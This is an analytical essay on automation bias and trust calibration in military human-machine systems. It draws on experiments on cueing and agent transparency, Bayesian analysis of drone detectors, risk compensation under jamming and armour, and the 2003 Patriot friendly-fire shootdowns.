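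The cues that help people most can also do the most harm when they are wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, 2023), 56 people wore an augmented-reality headset and looked for one object among 48 in a room. They searched without help or with an arrow, a small map, or a picture of the object. For one group, the cue was wrong in 17 per cent of trials. The arrow and the map, which showed where the object was, helped more than the picture, which showed what it looked like. But people were also more likely to follow the most effective cue blindly when it was wrong. The picture still requires the wearer to look at the objects and compare them, an advantage that average search times don't show.

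### Evidence, explanations and transparency

Showing the raw evidence beside the conclusion lets people check it. The crew's tablet could display "hostile, 310 degrees" with a camera image taken in that direction, and the crew could see if the object was a bird. An explanation of how the software reached its conclusion is a weaker check because it usually draws on the same data. "Hostile because the signal matches the drone library" seems to support the label, but if the label is wrong because the library is out of date, the explanation is wrong too.

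This may be why explanations have a mixed record. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made this more likely. Earlier research found that explaining a system's errors tended to increase trust in it.

The US military has nevertheless invested heavily in making systems explain themselves. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that defence research concentrated on building transparency into systems more than on studying trust in human-machine teams directly. The best-known scheme comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, who in 2014 divided what a system should communicate into three levels:

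| Level | What the operator learns | On the crew's tablet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing or proposing | "Jam the signal at 310 degrees" |
| 2 | Why, including the constraints it has considered | "The signal matches a known attack drone; no friendly flights listed there" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Link likely to fail within 3 seconds; own radio may drop out" |

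Mercado and colleagues tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency settings: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants made better decisions as transparency increased, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

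This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the experiment used errors that explanations readily expose. The agent went wrong because it lacked information that the participants had, such as what the commander wanted, and displaying its reasons made that gap visible. The display would be much less useful if the agent's own sensor data were false. An agent that fails three times in eight also keeps people alert, whereas a detector that rarely fails does not. Participants made better decisions with more transparency, but their trust also rose even though the agent was wrong equally often throughout, so it is hard to say that their trust became better calibrated.

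Later research supports the scheme in part. A review of 17 studies by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), found promising effects on performance and situation awareness without a general increase in workload. In the simulated convoy experiments that Wright, Chen and colleagues describe in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), access to the agent's reasoning made operators less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically, but they became more complacent again when additional information made the situation ambiguous.

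Soldiers also have to be able to use the information a system gives them. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that making AI understandable has limits. Even experts may not understand how some systems work, and the army will rarely pair a system with someone expert enough to audit its output. Commanders also have less time to follow its logic as decisions speed up. Hawkins suspects that inexperienced leaders will defer to the system most. That is a personal judgement, but people can read an explanation without being able to find fault with it.

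### Asking for consent or waiting for a veto

Some systems act only if a person approves, while others announce an action and carry it out unless someone stops them. If the person is too busy, distracted or unsure to respond, the first kind does nothing and the second goes ahead. In a vehicle under attack, people are in that position much of the time.

In a hypothetical battle, the crew's kit detects 100 drones, 90 hostile and 10 friendly, and recommends jamming all of them. The commander has time to examine 54 of the hostile drones and 6 of the friendly ones, and judges all 60 correctly.

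| | Hostile drones jammed | Hostile drones that get through | Friendly drones jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kit needs consent | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| The kit acts unless vetoed | 90 | 0 | 4 |

With these numbers, consent is the better rule only if losing a friendly drone is more than nine times as bad as letting a hostile one through. Losing a small reconnaissance drone clearly isn't that bad, but a missile battery could shoot down an aircraft with a crew, which may well be. This is why the choice of mode matters so much in the Patriot and Aegis cases.

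The table is based on a commander who examines each drone before approving its jamming. A commander who taps "approve" for the remaining 40 without examining them jams all 90 hostile drones and 4 friendly ones, as under the veto rule, although a human still formally authorises every action. The temptation to do this is greatest when the interface presents a finished recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when users get no feedback about the system's confidence in individual cases.

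People also tend to rely on a system more when disagreeing with it takes more work. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when an organisation requires lengthy justifications for overruling a system, people become less willing to do it, even with good reason. An interface can have the same effect if approving takes one tap and refusing takes three screens. Equalising the effort is probably the easiest improvement to make, although in veto mode refusing has to be quicker still, because the operator has limited time to do it.

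### Making acceptance slower

Unlike most interface design, the reflection machines and defeaters that Jovchevski and colleagues propose make a recommendation harder to accept, by presenting the user with questions and warnings first. Ventura and colleagues summarise research on a related method, in which people must commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This reduced over-reliance and could improve the joint performance of person and machine.

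One objection is that people may trust the reflection machine too much instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions rather than asserting facts, so people have less to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because a program that asks "Could this be a civilian vehicle?" about only some targets is still giving operators information, and they will soon notice which targets it doesn't question.

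A second objection is that answering the questions becomes a mere routine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this could happen. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to the substance of an answer, which language models are well suited to ask. They also warn that, over months of use, the person and the model may adapt to each other until the questioning becomes superficial.

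The most serious drawback in combat is the delay. A drone flying at 25 metres per second that appears on the tablet at a distance of one kilometre takes 40 seconds to arrive. If the crew must first spend 15 seconds reading and answering a question, the drone covers 375 metres in that time. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore want reflection machines used earlier, such as when planners decide which targets a system may engage. For the vehicle crew, the right moment would be the evening before, when the commander sets the jammer to automatic. A program could then ask which friendly units will be flying nearby and what the crew will do about drones that the detector cannot pick up.

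A reflection machine needs a recommendation to question, and a detector that has missed a drone does not produce one. Defeaters can still work in this situation, since a second sensor can raise the alarm when the first shows nothing. They also take only a glance to read. Jovchevski and colleagues think that defeaters which offer evidence against a conclusion counter automation bias better than those which only cast doubt on the data. This is probably true for a crew under pressure, because "engine noise to the north" gives them a place to look, whereas after "reception poor" they still have to work out what to do. Too many such warnings would leave operators redoing the machine's work, and nobody has established where that limit lies.

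### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Most of these designs aim to match people's trust to the system's performance. An easy way to attempt this is to tell users about the system's weaknesses before they start, which the Ventura experiment tested. A broadly representative sample of 418 people in the UK rated the skin-cancer classifier's predictions in 15 cases. Beforehand, some saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learnt that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the result considerably.

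Only that last disclosure made a reliable difference, and only compared with people who had seen no examples. The effect was small and appeared on only some measures. Whether the examples were flattering or unflattering made no difference. People's ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people see matter more than what they learn beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well participants' trust ratings matched the system's performance, while the introductory information added about 3 per cent. But the researchers measured this match by comparing each rating with the classifier's performance on the cases that person saw, so the set could affect the match without affecting trust. If everyone had given a rating of 70, people who saw the classifier get 60 per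 cent of cases right would have been 10 points out, and people who saw it get 85 per cent right would have been 15 points out. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which suggests that much of the 31 per cent comes from this method.

The participants also did not learn the correct diagnoses, so the study shows little about what people can learn from experience with feedback. It is more relevant to a crew whose detector never reveals what it missed. They could use the detector for months without getting better at judging it. However, the participants were members of the public rating predictions at home, and a soldier who has heard that a jammer does not work against drones controlled by cable has a stronger reason to remember that limitation.

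Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and argue that calibration is often the wrong goal. They start from a distinction in decision theory. In a *small world*, people know all the possible outcomes and know, or could in principle find out, the probabilities. In a *large world*, they don't know all the possible outcomes, or even everything about the present situation. In their example, a hiker at a fork asks an AI tool for the shorter path. The tool answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool was perfectly calibrated, but that didn't prevent the injury.

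In their account, calibration covers only whether to hand a choice over to the machine. It doesn't cover which strategy to use, such as waiting or asking someone else, or what the goals and options are. Measuring calibration also requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, which many real decisions don't have. They want AI systems to help people work out what they are uncertain about, instead of mainly producing recommendations to accept or reject.

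Benk and Sokol acknowledge that judging decisions by their process goes against a strong instinct, because most people would refuse to call the hiker's decision a success, however sensible the reasoning behind it. They also acknowledge that some researchers think calibration only needs a better mathematical definition. They answer that existing attempts at one assume known goals and known probabilities, as in the small world.

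Their argument is stronger for some military systems than for others. The person in a rifle sight either is a friend or is not, and a soldier with a second to decide needs calibrated trust in the aid. The vehicle crew's larger problem is closer to the hiker's. They could know exactly how often their detector catches radio-controlled drones and still never ask what else might attack them. A more precise confidence display would not correct that way of framing the problem, but knowing the limits of the detector's coverage would. Knowing those limits is part of knowing what the detector can do, so calibration remains a useful goal as long as it covers the threats a system misses entirely, as well as its accuracy on those it can detect.

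Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, stress that people need to adjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information. An introductory briefing can't make those adjustments for them during use, but a display that changes with conditions at least gives them information to base them on.

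### The US Army's headset

A display that a soldier wears involves all of these choices. The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) began as a military version of Microsoft's HoloLens headset. It combines night vision and thermal imaging with maps, navigation symbols and the positions of friendly troops, and can show the view from the rifle's sight. The soldier no longer has to look down at a tablet, but now sees everything else through the interface.

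In testing, soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with the first version, IVAS 1.0, than with their existing equipment, according to the annual report for 2022 from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees independent testing of new equipment. Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. Soldiers also complained of poor performance in low light, limited peripheral vision and difficulty telling friend from foe.

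The army had the headset redesigned, and in 2025 the defence company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft. That September, the army awarded Anduril and another company, Rivet, contracts to build prototypes of a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. The 2022 results describe hardware that these companies are replacing, so they are not evidence about the new designs.

Soldiers who get headaches from a headset and shoot worse with it are likely to take it off, which is disuse rather than over-confidence. Over-reliance becomes the greater risk once a headset is comfortable and usually right. A friendly symbol in the display seems to belong to the person it hovers over, but if the headset's compass is wrong by two degrees, the symbol for a soldier 300 metres away appears about 10 metres to one side. In a street or a tree line, that may be enough to mark someone else as a friend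 or leave the real friend without a symbol. Position reports that are half a minute old can add a larger error. Designers can widen the symbol into a band as the errors grow, or remove it when they become too large, but wearers must then understand that a person without a symbol may still be on their side.

The cueing experiments suggest that marking enemies in a headset will probably help soldiers find those enemies, but may make them slower to notice an unmarked one nearby. Counting hits on marked targets would show only the benefit, so to measure any delay, testers would have to include some enemies that the headset does not detect.

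## When can a protective system leave soldiers less safe?

A drone detector is silent for most of the day, so a crew makes far more decisions during its silence than during its alarms. What each of them means depends on three quantities. Let q be the chance of a threat in a given hour, h the hit rate (the share of threats that set off the alarm) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of threat-free hours in which it sounds anyway). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

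P(threat | alarm) = qh / [qh + (1 − q)f]

P(threat | silence) = q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

In this example with invented numbers, a threat is present in 2 per cent of hours (q), the detector catches 90 per cent of threats (h), and it gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the hours without a threat (f). In 10,000 hours there are 200 threats, of which the detector catches 180 and misses 20. In the other 9,800 hours it gives 490 false alarms and stays silent 9,310 times. The chance of a threat is therefore 27 per cent when the alarm sounds (180 in 670) and 0.2 per cent when it is silent (20 in 9,330).

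Now suppose the enemy controls half of its drones through fibre-optic cables, and the detector cannot pick up those drones. The hit rate falls to 45 per cent, if we ignore the occasional false alarm that coincides with an undetected drone.

| In 10,000 hours | All threats detectable | Half the threats undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 670 | 580 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 27% | 16% |
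| Threats without an alarm | 20 | 110 |
| Chance of a threat in a silent hour | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The risk in an hour when the tablet is silent has risen more than fivefold, but the crew would struggle to notice because the number of alerts has only fallen from about seven to about six in 100 hours. Over 100 silent hours, the chance of at least one drone arriving without warning has risen from 19 to 69 per cent, assuming that the hours are independent. A better detector of the same kind would hardly help, because even if it caught every radio-controlled drone, the risk in a silent hour would still be 1.1 per cent.

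Over-confidence about the detector's coverage puts lives at risk when the risk the crew believe they face and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which they would act. Suppose they keep a lookout whenever they think the chance of a drone in the next hour is above 0.5 per cent. Believing the risk is 0.2 per cent, they send the lookout to rest, which would be right if the detector covered everything. But the true risk is 1.2 per cent, so they should have kept the lookout in place. With a threshold of 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent, their mistake would make no difference, because they would make the same decision at either level of risk.

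By the same reasoning, the crew should respond to practically every alarm, although about three in four are false. A 27 per cent chance of a drone is far more than enough to justify taking cover.

### What errors teach a crew

Soldiers in a vehicle learn from the errors they notice, not from this arithmetic. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on silence. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. The formulas support this distinction. If the false-alarm rate in the first example rose from 5 to 20 per cent, alarms would become much less informative, but the risk during silence would rise only from 0.21 to 0.25 per cent, so a crew that gets many false alarms has almost no reason to trust silence less.

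People seem to trust it less anyway. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students pressed a key whenever the gauge left its permitted range, a failure that happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

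Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alert often missed failures responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alert. But they had learnt not to rely on the alert's silence, and they accepted that silence in only 5 per cent of the misses.

False alarms hurt performance both when the alert sounded and when it stayed silent. Students with the over-sensitive alert took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, whereas students without an aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. In trials where their alert stayed silent, they also steered worse than students with the perfect alert. Silence always meant there was no failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge, but they evidently kept checking it. Overall, they were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students without an aid.

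Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to regard the whole device as error-prone. Alternatively, the extra alerts may have distracted the students, or the students may have been checking the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. Each group had only eight students, and few armies would field a detector that misses four threats in five. The students also learnt after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that vehicle crews seldom get.

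If soldiers judge a detector's silence partly by how accurate its alarms are, the shift to cable-guided drones is especially dangerous. A drone that the detector can't pick up causes no false alarms, so it gives the crew no reason to distrust the detector. A software update that removes false alarms would improve the crew's response to real ones, but it might also persuade them to stop looking up, even though the detector can't pick up any more types of drone than before.

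Making the detector more sensitive can lead the crew to act on fewer real threats if the extra false alarms make them respond less often. Suppose a lower threshold raises the hit rate in the first example from 90 to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 15 per cent. The detector catches 190 of the 200 threats instead of 180, but only 11 per cent of its alarms are real. If the crew responded to 90 per cent of alarms before and responds to 60 per cent now, they act on 114 real threats, down from 162.

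### How much extra exposure can a defence absorb?

A jammer or an interceptor changes the sum because it stops attacks as well as announcing them. Suppose it stops a share p of attacks, and soldiers who have it raise their exposure from E₀ to E₁. Exposure here means the number of attacks they would face, which might grow because they drive further, stay longer in the open or bunch together. Without the defence, successful attacks are proportional to E₀. With it, they are proportional to E₁(1 − p). The soldiers are worse off when

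E₁/E₀ > 1/(1 − p)

If p is 80 per cent, exposure can rise fivefold before the soldiers become less safe than they were without the system. Exposure can double if p is 50 per cent, but it can rise by only a quarter if p is 20 per cent. A unit might easily increase its exposure by that much if it drives ten miles where it used to drive eight.

Soldiers who drive no farther than before can also end up less safe if they give up older precautions for a new defence that stops a smaller share of attacks. Suppose nets, camouflage and a lookout together stop 40 of every 100 attacks, and a new jammer stops 60. A crew that relies on the jammer alone suffers 40 successful attacks, down from 60 before it arrived. A crew that also keeps the older precautions suffers 24, if the defences work independently. The first crew has given up some protection but is still safer than it was. If the enemy then adapts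 and the jammer stops only 30 attacks, that crew suffers 70, which is 10 more than before it had the jammer.

Accepting extra exposure can still be reasonable. A commander who doubles the number of patrols because a new vehicle halves the risk of each one can expect the same number of casualties as before, and may think the extra patrols worthwhile. Psychologists and economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because they feel better protected, and people can do this even when they judge the risk accurately. They are over-confident when they choose the new level of exposure using the wrong value of p.

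In the extreme case, soldiers raise their exposure until they believe their risk is back to the level they accepted before. If they believe the defence stops a share b of attacks and it actually stops a share p, their true risk becomes (1 − p)/(1 − b) times the old one. Believing 80 per cent when the truth is 60 per cent doubles the risk, as does believing 95 per cent when the truth is 90 per cent. For these soldiers, an error of a few percentage points about a very good defence can therefore be as dangerous as a much larger error about a mediocre one.

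### Do protected people take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the safety features the US government required in new cars had not reduced road deaths. His tentative explanation, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, was that drivers who were less likely to die in any one accident drove more "intensely". Later studies found that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely.

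Whether people compensate enough to cancel the whole benefit is contested. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Cohen and Einav found that belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that they made people drive more carelessly. Even evidence in Peltzman's favour can come from cases where the protection far outweighed the added risk. One example is a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, cited on Econlib, of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Accidents per race increased, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. In terms of the exposure test, E₁ rose, but p was so high that the rise did drivers little harm.

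According to the World Economic Forum's *Risk Compensation*, researchers used virtual reality to place roofers six metres above the ground, and the roofers' risk-taking rose by 55 per cent when they had full safety gear. If risk-taking translates directly into falls, the gear has to prevent at least 35 per cent of the resulting injuries for the roofers to be safer overall. A good harness should do that, but a drone jammer would not provide the same level of protection against mostly cable-guided drones, because they don't rely on a radio link that it can jam.

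The people in these examples knew they were protected and took more of the risk that the protection reduced. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reported that participants wearing a bicycle helmet took more risks than those wearing a baseball cap, in a task that a helmet could not make safer. Participants were told that the headgear was only there to hold a piece of equipment. If the effect is real, part of risk compensation doesn't depend on what people believe their equipment protects them from, and briefing them on its limits would not remove that part. However, this is a single laboratory result. Gamble told The Irish Times, for *Wearing a bike helmet ‘increases risk-taking behaviour’*, that feeling protected might even affect how soldiers in body armour make strategic decisions, but this was speculation, and the experiment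 involved no soldiers.

### What heavier vehicles did for American soldiers

Direct military evidence is thin. The most relevant study concerns armour, and it measured deaths and mileage but did not ask soldiers what they believed. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) followed about a fifth of the US Army's battalions in one theatre of war for 71 months. Over that period, the army replaced light vehicles (about $50,000 each) with better-protected ones ($170,000), and later replaced many of those with heavily protected ones ($600,000). The Pentagon did not let the researchers name the vehicles, but Breaking Defense (2012), which covered the argument that followed, identifies the heaviest as MRAPs, trucks built to withstand mines and roadside bombs.

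Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated that replacing 100 of an infantry unit's light vehicles with medium ones reduced its deaths by between 0.04 and 0.43 a month, depending on which other influences they controlled for. Switching to the heaviest vehicles brought no appreciable further reduction. Most of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, and the heaviest vehicles arrived when the fighting had already died down, so there were few deaths left to prevent. The average heavy vehicle belonged to a unit with casualties on 0.1 days a month, compared with 0.44 for the average medium one. After a rough correction for this, they concluded that the heaviest vehicles might have been well worth their price in a more violent period.

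Franz Gayl, a critic of the study, wanted researchers to examine casualty reports attack by attack. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles* (2013), Rohlfs and Sullivan accepted that a soldier who drives over a bomb is safer in the heaviest vehicle, but objected that Gayl's method assumes everyone behaves the same in every vehicle. The exposure test shows why the two sides could disagree about the same war. Deaths per attack measure 1 − p, while a unit's total deaths measure E₁(1 − p), so they also reflect any change in how soldiers and their attackers behave.

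Risk compensation would produce a gap between the two measures, but so would other things. Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest two explanations, neither of which they measured. Safer vehicles may have made troops more willing to take risks. Insurgents may also have stopped bombing heavy vehicles and attacked soldiers on foot instead, which would have nothing to do with the soldiers' trust in their armour. Even if neither happened, the calm period and the imprecise estimates could explain the missing benefit.

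The mileage figures in the 2011 paper come closer to showing changed behaviour, and they differ between kinds of unit:

- Infantry units showed no consistent change in how far they drove.
- Artillery, engineer and military police units, which the study grouped together, drove much more. Each heavy vehicle that took the place of a light one added 600 to 700 miles a month, when the average vehicle covered 467. Their deaths did not go up, and the estimates point towards a decrease, although a very uncertain one.
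- Armoured and cavalry units tended to use tanks and other tracked vehicles less once they had better-protected wheeled ones, and their deaths tended to rise.

The second group looks most like ordinary risk compensation, with protection that outweighed the extra exposure. The third looks like the crew that swaps its nets for a jammer, since these units were giving up vehicles with heavier armour and more firepower. Rohlfs and Sullivan, in their reply to Gayl, call this strong evidence of substitution and say that the units used their wheeled vehicles more. The 2011 estimates don't fully support that. After the heaviest vehicles arrived, armoured and cavalry units drove slightly less in protected wheeled vehicles and more in unarmoured trucks. Mileage also doesn't show why units chose one vehicle over another. A commander may leave the tanks behind to save fuel, spare the roads or follow an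 order, without believing that the new truck is just as safe.

### When the enemy lowers p

A jammer can lose most of its value within months, much faster than armour does. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Suppose a Russian crew has a jammer that stops 80 per cent of radio-controlled drones, an invented figure, and no fibre-optic ones, which are guided by cable. The jammer would stop 64 per cent of all attacks when a fifth of the drones are fibre-optic, but only 24 per cent when 70 per cent are.

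If the crew doubled its exposure when the jammer arrived, it would at first suffer 28 per cent fewer successful attacks than it did without the jammer. After the enemy changed its drones, the crew would suffer 52 per cent more than it did without the jammer, even though the jammer still worked as well as when it arrived and the crew had done nothing new. The real mix of attacks on any one vehicle will differ from the National Guard's overall mix, but the direction of the change is clear.

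Good jamming also gives the enemy a reason to make this change. If a jammer stops 80 per cent of radio-controlled drones, an attacker must launch five on average for each one that gets through. Leaving aside broken cables and other handicaps, a drone on a cable is then the cheaper weapon if it costs less than five times as much. Against a jammer that stops half, it would have to cost less than twice as much. An army that measures p in trials against last year's drones is therefore likely to overestimate the p its soldiers will get, and the error will tend to be largest for the jammers that did best in the trials.

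Fibre-optic guidance is spreading to new weapons and new wars. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, warned in November that Russia had increased its use of Molniya drones guided by fibre-optic cable. In southern Lebanon, Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic drone attacking an Israeli tank in late March 2026. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) reports that the drones have inflicted losses on Israeli forces, and quotes an estimate by a military expert close to Hezbollah that they cost $300 to $400 each.

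Arab News' *How fiber-optic drones are changing the face of modern warfare* (2026) describes the result as a dangerous gap in Israel's defences. That is a documented loss of protection, but neither article shows that tank crews believed their equipment would stop a drone on a cable, or that they left off nets or lookouts as a result. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, told Stracquadanio that it was surprising to see the Israeli military "not fully accounting" for these drones, but he was talking about an organisation's preparations, not the crews' beliefs. The attacks on Tower 22, Port Shuaiba and the Gaza barrier also require distinguishing what people believed from what they lacked.

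### The limits of vehicle active protection

Active protection uses radar to detect the incoming object, not its radio link, so controlling a drone by cable instead of radio gives the attacker no particular advantage. However, a radar tuned to fast rockets may ignore slow objects, which keeps the vehicle from firing at birds but can also let a drone through. A drone can also dive onto the roof at a steeper angle than the radar or launcher can handle, and the launcher holds a limited number of charges.

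The last of these makes p depend on how many drones the enemy sends. A system might stop 80 per cent of attacks while it has charges, but carry only enough for four. It would stop 80 per cent of the drones in an attack of four but only 40 per cent in an attack of eight, because it would have no charges left for the last four. A crew that has only seen the system face single missiles has seen it only in the conditions where it performs best.

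It is hard to establish how far real systems suffer from these limits, because much of the public evidence comes from partisan sources. In *Комплекс активной защиты "Арена-М" показывает себя лучше зарубежных аналогов* (2026), an article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, the Moscow analyst Yuri Lyamin says that Israel's Trophy system, fitted to its Merkava tanks in Lebanon, intercepted anti-tank missiles but did not react at all to approaching drones. He contrasts it with Russia's Arena-M, which supposedly does work against drones. The claim about Trophy may be true, but the article promotes a rival product. Four days later, *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026), in the same newspaper, conceded that there were not yet any overall data on how Arena-M performs in battle.

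Novinky's *Rusko vylepšilo protidronovou obranu tanků, na průlom to nestačilo* (2026), a Czech report, reports that Russia sent T-72B3A tanks fitted with Arena-M into its summer push towards Dobropillia in eastern Ukraine, and that Ukrainian forces destroyed one of them after using up several drones. The loss fits the example of the limited charges, but it could also mean that the system stopped most of the drones and failed once by bad luck. Forcing the enemy to use several drones on one tank has some value. There is no sign in the article that the crew thought themselves invulnerable or drove more boldly because of Arena-M.

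Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank* (2026) reports that in November 2026 German soldiers in Lithuania fitted a home-made cage of metal mesh to a Leopard 2A7A1 that already carried Trophy, an active protection system. This is better evidence of what a crew thinks of its active protection, and it suggests that these soldiers were not over-confident. If they had believed that Trophy covered every drone, they would have had little reason to add the cage.

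## What happened when air-defence crews relied on automated identification?

An air-defence crew watches *tracks*, which are radar contacts that a computer follows and labels. The crew needs to know what each one is, such as an aircraft or a missile, and whose it is. Software infers the type of object from its speed, height and flight path, while identification friend or foe (IFF) helps to establish its side. A crew that gets either answer wrong may kill its own comrades or civilians. American crews with highly automated equipment shot down an airliner in 1988, two friendly jets in 2003 and another in 2024. The equipment gave misleading information to the crews who shot down the jets, but it had the right data about the airliner, which the crew misinterpreted.

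### Patriot, 2003: two missiles that did not exist

The US Army's Patriot system defends bases and troops against aircraft and missiles. A radar tracks objects in the air, and a small crew watches the tracks on screens in a van near the launchers. An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator vetoes the shot.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and shot it down, killing both crew members. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, reports that American investigators judged the shot to be self-defence and thought the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working.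 The Royal Air Force's board also found problems on the battery's side, including the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile, unrealistic training, and missing communications equipment, which left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace.

An anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar, so the crew had reason to think that waiting could kill them. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause could still have given the system time to correct its label or the crew time to check it, and that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area.

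If the enemy has no such missiles in the air, every missile label is false, however good the software is. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, and 20,000 friendly flights pass the battery. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but a crew that always fires on the label will shoot down two friendly jets.

The second shootdown followed from an attempt to prevent another mistake. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. To prepare for a possible shot, the battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the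 first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Hawley's 2007 review says that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18. If the later, more detailed account is right, the crew was responding to a missile that did not exist, so better software for telling jets from missiles would not have saved the pilot. Someone had to notice that there was no missile, or remember that in automatic mode, ordering the launchers from standby to "ready" would make them fire. A display that warned of this before the launchers became ready might have prevented the shot.

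An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army had trained them to do.

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets. The often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent is the share of those engagements that were mistakes. The chance that a battery would fire on any one passing friendly aircraft was far smaller. With so few engagements, the 18 per cent figure is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent.

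### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He led the research that army general Michael Vane requested after the shootdowns. Vane worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators, and described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

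Hawley traces that trust back to the system's design. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the army came to rely on it because it appeared to succeed. Kahn and colleagues note that official guidance had made automatic mode the default by 2002.

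Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley found that developers did not fully correct this and that operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but never tested whether they could. It also cut training and used less experienced crews after 1991. The official board criticised the training as "rote drills", and the culture of Patriot units encouraged crews to react fast and not to question the system.

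Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Someone who has practised only drills will probably not recognise a wrong label, so the shot will go ahead whether the system is in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong engagement. That does not fit Hawley's account of the F/A-18 incident, but it could be true of the Tornado, in which case requiring human approval did not change the outcome.

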